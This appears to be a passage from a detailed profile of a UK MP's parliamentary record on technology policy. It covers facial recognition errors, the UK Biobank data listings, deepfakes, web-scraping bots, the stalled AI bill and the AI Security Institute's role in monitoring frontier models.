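That summer the whole Committee asked the government to explain how it would define and pursue technology sovereignty. According to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, the Committee cited American export controls meant to stop the AI company Anthropic from offering its latest models to non-US citizens. The episode supports Gardner's caution about foreign suppliers, although the danger came from a government rather than a company's empty promises. It also shows the limits of a £500 million fund, which is far too small to build a British equivalent of those models.

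### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

On 9 February and 23 March 2026, Gardner asked the Home Office the same question about using technology to make the police more efficient. An MP who asks such a question can then ask a follow-up that the minister has not seen in advance. Westminster Brief records that Gardner used her February follow-up to ask about monkey dust, a drug that causes serious problems in Stoke. In March she asked about facial recognition.

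Gardner told the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, that there had been "a number of wrongful arrests" linked to live facial recognition, and that one police force had paused its use of the technology the week before because of racial bias. She asked for reassurance that the safeguards and auditing were robust and transparent, and asked when the government would publish its facial recognition framework. Mahmood gave the reassurance and said that police could use the live technology only in targeted, time-limited operations to find people on a watchlist (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). She gave no date for the framework but promised proposals "in due course".

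Gardner may have had the wrong technology in mind. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture, such as a security camera image, with the 16.5 million images in a national police database. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, found that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026, while forces across the UK were using retrospective searches. According to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026), the Home Office said in February that it knew of nobody arrested by mistake because of live facial recognition in the past year. Russell Webster notes in a summary of the evidence that the wrongful arrest of an Asian man that January involved a retrospective search. The Home Office may not hear about every mistake, and misidentification can also harm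 people who are not arrested. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police stopped and questioned Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after a live system misidentified him.

Mahmood's answer covered watchlists and time-limited operations, which are safeguards on live facial recognition and would not have protected the man arrested in January. Two days later, in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the Home Office said inspectors would examine retrospective facial recognition, including whether it had led to wrongful arrests.

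Gardner's remarks about bias were better supported. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had raised the issue with the government four days earlier, in a letter published by UK Parliament. The letter cited the campaign group Liberty, which had pointed out that, at certain settings, police software was 100 times more likely to produce a false match for an Asian face than for a white one. Police can set the system to require a closer match before it raises an alert, which reduces false matches but misses more wanted people.

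The framework was still not in place in July. A Lords minister said a police reform bill would bring clearer rules and independent oversight (Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026)), and Mahmood defended the delay (Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*).

### The UK Biobank data

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data from 500,000 volunteers for researchers. On 23 April 2026 Murray told the Commons that sellers had advertised its data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China, and that at least one of three listings appeared to cover every volunteer. Three Chinese research institutions had legitimate access to the data but had apparently broken their contracts by downloading it. The listings had come down, apparently before anyone bought the data. The data did not include names, addresses or telephone numbers.

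Gardner praised UK Biobank as "an excellent resource" that was working hard to make its data unbiased and representative. The data is not yet representative, because only about one in twenty of the people invited took part, and those who did were healthier and better off than average. She then asked Murray to "again reassure us" that the data was "scrupulously anonymised" and that identifying people from it would be "exceptionally difficult and unlikely". Murray said, "Yes, I can give that assurance."

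Murray had been more careful earlier in the same session. When the Conservative Lincoln Jopp asked whether someone could piece together a volunteer's identity, Murray said that it would be wrong to give a 100% assurance, though it would take "a very advanced" use of the data. Both answers are in Parallel Parliament (2026). The two answers are just about compatible, but a volunteer who heard only the reply to Gardner would have been too confident.

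Murray's own list of what the data might contain suggests that identification could be fairly easy for someone who already knew a little about a volunteer. The list included sex, month and year of birth, assessment centre and date of attendance. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 at 22 centres, so there are about 400 possible birth months:

22 centres × 2 sexes × 400 birth months = 17,600 combinations

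That puts an average of about 28 volunteers in each combination. Adding the date of the visit would often leave only one, and a relative or colleague might remember that date. The privacy group medConfidential argued the same day, in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), that anyone who knows something about a volunteer can find the rest of the record. UK Biobank (2026) disagreed in its oversight committee's report that June, saying that the data it supplies to researchers does not identify anyone directly or indirectly.

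Gardner's question was much gentler than her earlier writing on algorithms, in which she assumed that systems would fail and asked what would happen to the people affected. This time, she did not ask what volunteers could do if someone identified them. She was probably trying to keep people from withdrawing from a study she valued. Other Labour MPs asked similar questions.

### Deepfakes, scraping bots and private messages

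Gardner questioned Kendall again at a Committee hearing on 8 July 2026, shortly after unrest in Belfast. She was concerned that people saw false AI-generated videos on social media and then moved to private Facebook groups and messaging apps such as Telegram to organise. Kendall had told the Committee that new crisis rules would cover only "user-to-user" services, and that messaging apps would be included only if they met that definition. Gardner asked how a messaging app could fail to meet it. Kendall said she was acting within current law and that there was more to do, but did not explain the definition.

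Gardner also doubted that social media companies could regulate themselves when they earned advertising money from whatever held people's attention. Kendall referred her to a government taskforce on online advertising. Onwurah interrupted to ask what it had done, and Kendall conceded that it had not yet published any recommendations.

Gardner repeated her view on copyright that creators cannot be paid unless they know who has used their work. She told Kendall about a private member's bill (one brought by an individual MP or peer) that would require bots collecting material from websites to identify themselves and state their purpose. She called the bill, which was not her own, "light-touch". Kendall had not heard of it but promised to look at it.

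The bill would be useful because a website can block or charge a bot only if it knows what the bot is. But bots can lie about their identity, so without enforcement the rule would mostly affect honest companies. It would also not help artists whose work is already in a training set. In January 2025 Gardner wanted developers to disclose their training data, which would have covered those artists. The bot proposal is a smaller request, but perhaps a government still undecided on copyright could accept it.

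She finished with what she called "a personal annoyance", telling Kendall that everyone should have "rights to their own voice and their own image". Wikipedia attributes this line to Gardner, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), confirms it. English law has no such general right. A celebrity can sometimes sue over a false endorsement, but an unknown person whose voice is cloned must rely on laws written for other purposes, such as data protection. Gardner did not say how the right would work, or what exceptions it would need for satire and journalism. Kendall called digital copies of people's faces and voices "absolutely a priority" and promised to consider them over the summer and autumn. In May 2025, Chris Bryant had said only that he personally liked the idea.

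The government reorganised its departments soon afterwards. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), congratulates Narayan on becoming Minister for AI, a post split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Gardner's last known statements on AI are from the July hearing. Westminster Brief's list of her Commons contributions, which runs to 8 September, has nothing on AI after the UK Biobank question. The list leaves out Committee hearings and written questions, so she may have raised AI there. In the Chamber she spoke about housing developments and investment in Stoke. *Stoke-on-Trent MP Calls for Local Plan Pause Over Housing Numbers* (Goodwin, 2026) reported in November that she was urging the city council to reconsider its plans for thousands of new homes.

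## The AI bill, frontier AI and the AI Security Institute, 2024 to 2026

Gardner is known to have asked a minister about the promised AI bill only once. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave evidence to the Committee on 3 December 2024, she asked him what the main components would be of the bill, which she described as "a very tightly focused bit of legislation". No other member asked about it.

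Kyle named two components of the bill, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript. The bill would make frontier AI companies' existing voluntary safety commitments binding. It would also turn AISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Kyle wanted Parliament to set the institute's objectives in law so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it.

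He stressed that he was not raising the level of regulation, only putting the existing "voluntary code" on a statutory footing. DSIT later asked for "voluntary code" to be changed to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits", which are looser than the word "code" suggests. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a law that only forced companies to keep these promises would constrain the company with the laxest thresholds least. Fixing that would require the law to let someone else judge the thresholds, which seems hard to do without raising the level of regulation.

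### Who watches a model after its release

In her next question, Gardner told Kyle she was seriously worried about how little attention went to "post-deployment monitoring and control". She asked how AISI would work with the Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to speed up the approval of new products, and with ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research. She also asked who would monitor AI once it was in use.

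Kyle said the three organisations "will not interact". AISI would focus on testing models before release, and sector regulators would be responsible after that. He said he had tasked every regulator with assessing how AI would affect its sector. DSIT's later clarification of this passage was vaguer and mentioned only "working with regulators" on their expertise and resources.

This did not satisfy Gardner, who replied that "as you scale up, harms can also scale up". She pointed out that, in health, the MHRA oversees the development of a product and the CQC oversees the service that uses it, and problems can be missed at the handover. Onwurah suggested that Kyle write to the Committee about it.

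The gap is wider for a frontier model than for a medical device, because a medical device has a stated purpose. Users of a frontier model find applications that the testers never tried, and its developer may update it every few weeks, yet Kyle's plan did not make anyone responsible for monitoring the model itself. He told Gardner that AISI's testing took care of "all the issues you can imagine" before release, but the issues that nobody foresaw are a good reason to monitor a model afterwards.

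Her last question that day was whether the Committee should leave ARIA alone. Kyle said that government had to get used to risk, and described launching an official chatbot on business rules that had at one point started speaking French. Gardner called his attitude "fantastic". She evidently does not object to the government taking risks with new technology, at least when mistakes would do little harm.

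### The action plan and Stoke-on-Trent

On 13 January 2025 the government announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mainly about growth. It proposed AI growth zones, where developers could more easily get planning permission and electricity for data centres. Gardner told Kyle that the previous government had left Stoke-on-Trent behind and that the city had a great site and "energy innovations". She asked him to outline plans for using AI to bring investment to the city's "CreaTech hub", a cluster of businesses that combine creative work with technology.

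Kyle said the people of Stoke were "extremely lucky to have such a strong advocate" and that he was "eagerly awaiting" any interest the city showed in becoming a growth zone, but he offered no money or site. Earlier in the session he had said that places hurt by deindustrialisation, a description that fits Stoke, should benefit most. The zones that ministers named to MPs over the next 18 months were in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north and south Wales, and Lanarkshire.

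The plan also recommended supporting AISI, but Gardner did not ask about that. An MP normally gets one question after a ministerial statement, and as a new MP for a city that needs jobs, she had an obvious reason to ask about jobs instead.

### How the bill faded

Two days later, in a written parliamentary answer to an MP other than Gardner, a DSIT minister said the government still intended to introduce binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and to put AISI on "a permanent footing". "A permanent footing" is weaker than Kyle's phrase, because a permanent institute can still take orders from ministers.

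No bill followed that spring. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill by at least a year in favour of a more comprehensive one covering both safety and copyright. DSIT's answer of 1 September about an independent AI regulator, published in UK Parliament's records, did not mention the bill.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle later that month, and on 3 December 2025 she appeared before the Committee for the first time as technology secretary. Gardner, who had arrived late, asked only about AI assurance, which means checking, usually for a fee, whether an AI system is as safe, fair and accurate as its developer says. In September, DSIT had published a plan to expand the industry. Gardner said many assurance providers were unregulated. She asked whether a stronger assurance market would increase public trust in AI, and how the government would make sure it was well regulated.

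It was a good question, because assurance providers have much the same conflict of interest as financial auditors. The company being inspected usually pays the inspector and may prefer a lenient one, while the public cannot easily tell a careful inspection from a careless one. An unregulated market could therefore produce more certificates without making anything safer. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, replied that a fund to support the industry would open in the spring and that good governance gave customers confidence. Neither Mian nor Kendall said who would regulate the providers, and Gardner did not pursue the question.

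Onwurah then raised the bill, asking whether it would arrive before the assurance did, "yes or no?" The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) records Kendall's answer that she was thinking more about particular areas that might need action than about "a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah said that sounded like a no.

Kendall's reason does not apply to the bill that Kyle had described to Gardner a year earlier, which covered only a few companies and one institute. If the Guardian's report was right, ministers expanded the bill and then stopped favouring it because of its size. Kendall did not explain what was wrong with the original version.

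### The AI safety debate of December 2025

A week later MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had secured the debate, asked for an AI bill and warned that AISI relied on companies' goodwill. The transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025) contains no speech or intervention by Gardner.

Among the Labour backbenchers, Anneliese Dodds made the most specific requests. She asked for a timetable for the AI bill and asked whether it would require frontier models to be evaluated before release and companies to be open about safety. She did not entirely accept the government's view that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. She also cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated.

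Other Labour MPs had different priorities:

- Sarah Russell worried that the armed forces were building AI into their equipment without fully understanding it. She wanted appropriate regulation and suggested looking hard at the EU's.
- Neil Duncan-Jordan objected to a handful of companies making decisions about humanity's future behind closed doors, and called for broad international agreement. He had also proposed a levy on employers who replace large numbers of staff with AI.
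- Emily Darlington, who sits on the Committee with Gardner, asked for technical standards and for transparency about algorithms and chatbots.
- Mark Sewards wanted proportionate rules that left businesses room to experiment. He had released an AI version of himself for constituents and found that the restrictions that made it safe also made it much less useful.

Luke Charters spoke mostly about schools and health advice, and Chris Evans about novelists. Only Dodds asked for the AI bill by name, so Gardner's silence on it was not unusual among Labour MPs.

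Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on the Committee, argued against a law on the models themselves. He compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. In his view, most of the harms already existed and AI only made them quicker and easier to cause, so the law should deal with how people use it. That approach works well for fraud, but less well for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because by the time anyone sees the use it is too late to regulate it. Tyres also have their own safety standards, so his comparison does not rule out regulating models.

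The minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed with Wrigley that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use. But he also told MPs about a new offence that applies to AI models themselves if they are optimised for child sexual abuse. The government therefore accepts that some models are too dangerous to regulate only at the point of use. On the AI bill, Narayan said he could not speculate about future sessions of Parliament, and promised only to keep MPs informed about the timing of "any consultation". He said AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that companies had used the findings to strengthen safeguards against misuse in areas such as biological weapons. He did not say whether AISI would become independent or get a right of access to the models.

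### Gardner's silence on frontier AI in 2026

When Kendall returned to the Committee on 8 July 2026, nobody asked about the AI bill or AISI, and she did not mention either. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, she spoke about a ban on social media for under-16s, new laws on intimate deepfakes and a ban on "nudification" apps. These measures follow the area-by-area approach she had described in December, and none of them deals with the dangerous capabilities that AISI tests for. She also complained that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and still was not fully in force, which is an argument for starting early on frontier AI, where the technology moves even faster.

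Gardner's questions that day were about misinformation, copyright and deepfakes. In her Commons speeches and questions up to September 2026, she took no position on whether Parliament should regulate frontier models, and she did not comment on AISI's work that year in the debates and hearings covered here. She also did not mention the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill proposed by her Labour colleague Alex Sobel. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.) She may still support the bill, since MPs can back a colleague's bill or sign a public statement without speaking in Parliament.

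Gardner's written questions add little on AI. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Gardner* counted 123 by July 2026, 45 of them to the health department and four to DSIT. She seems to raise AI in person and to use written questions mainly for health and constituency matters.

Her silence is not evidence that she opposes frontier regulation or supports Dodds's proposals. In December 2024 she asked about the AI bill without criticising it, and complained that there was too little monitoring. The December debate lasted 90 minutes and speakers had three minutes each, so many MPs with views on AI did not give them. A Labour MP may also prefer to press a minister in private. A simpler explanation is that she spent her career on systems that make decisions about patients, students and benefit claimants, and still mostly asks about those.

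### How far her general views would carry over

In January 2025, while discussing copyright, Gardner called for "enforceable regulation" of generative AI and "meaningful transparency" about training data. Frontier models are generative models, so her demands would cover them for copyright purposes. It is less clear whether they would also help with the dangers that AISI studies.

Of her earlier views, her preference for enforceable rules applies best to frontier AI. In 2021 she and her co-authors argued that published principles could not prevent harm without statutory requirements. If she applied the same reasoning to the Seoul commitments, which are also published principles, she would want a law. But she would also need to say who should enforce it. Making AISI an arm's-length body would give it more independence from ministers, but not the power to demand a model from an unwilling company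 or stop a release.

For security risks, transparency would have to cover different information. A list of the books and songs in a training set helps an artist claim payment, but a regulator could learn little from it about whether the model can find weaknesses in a power station's software. To judge that, the regulator would need test results, reports of serious incidents and details of the safeguards. Gardner wanted artists as well as regulators to be able to use the information. That is sensible for copyright, but the public could see only part of the security information because some of it, such as a working method of attack, would be reckless to publish.

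She also wanted the rules to cover every model marketed in the UK. The rules would then apply to the American companies that make most frontier models, as long as those companies wanted British customers. They would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to help build its successor.

Redress is the hardest to apply to frontier AI. Gardner's writing on algorithms is largely about people who can challenge a decision and have it put right, such as a claimant whose disability support is restored, but nobody could put right an engineered pandemic. Monitoring after release, which she asked Kyle for, would help with models that run on the developer's own computers, since the developer can change or withdraw them. It would do much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Action on those models needs to come before release. Dodds wanted compulsory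 evaluations at that stage, and Gardner has not said whether she agrees.
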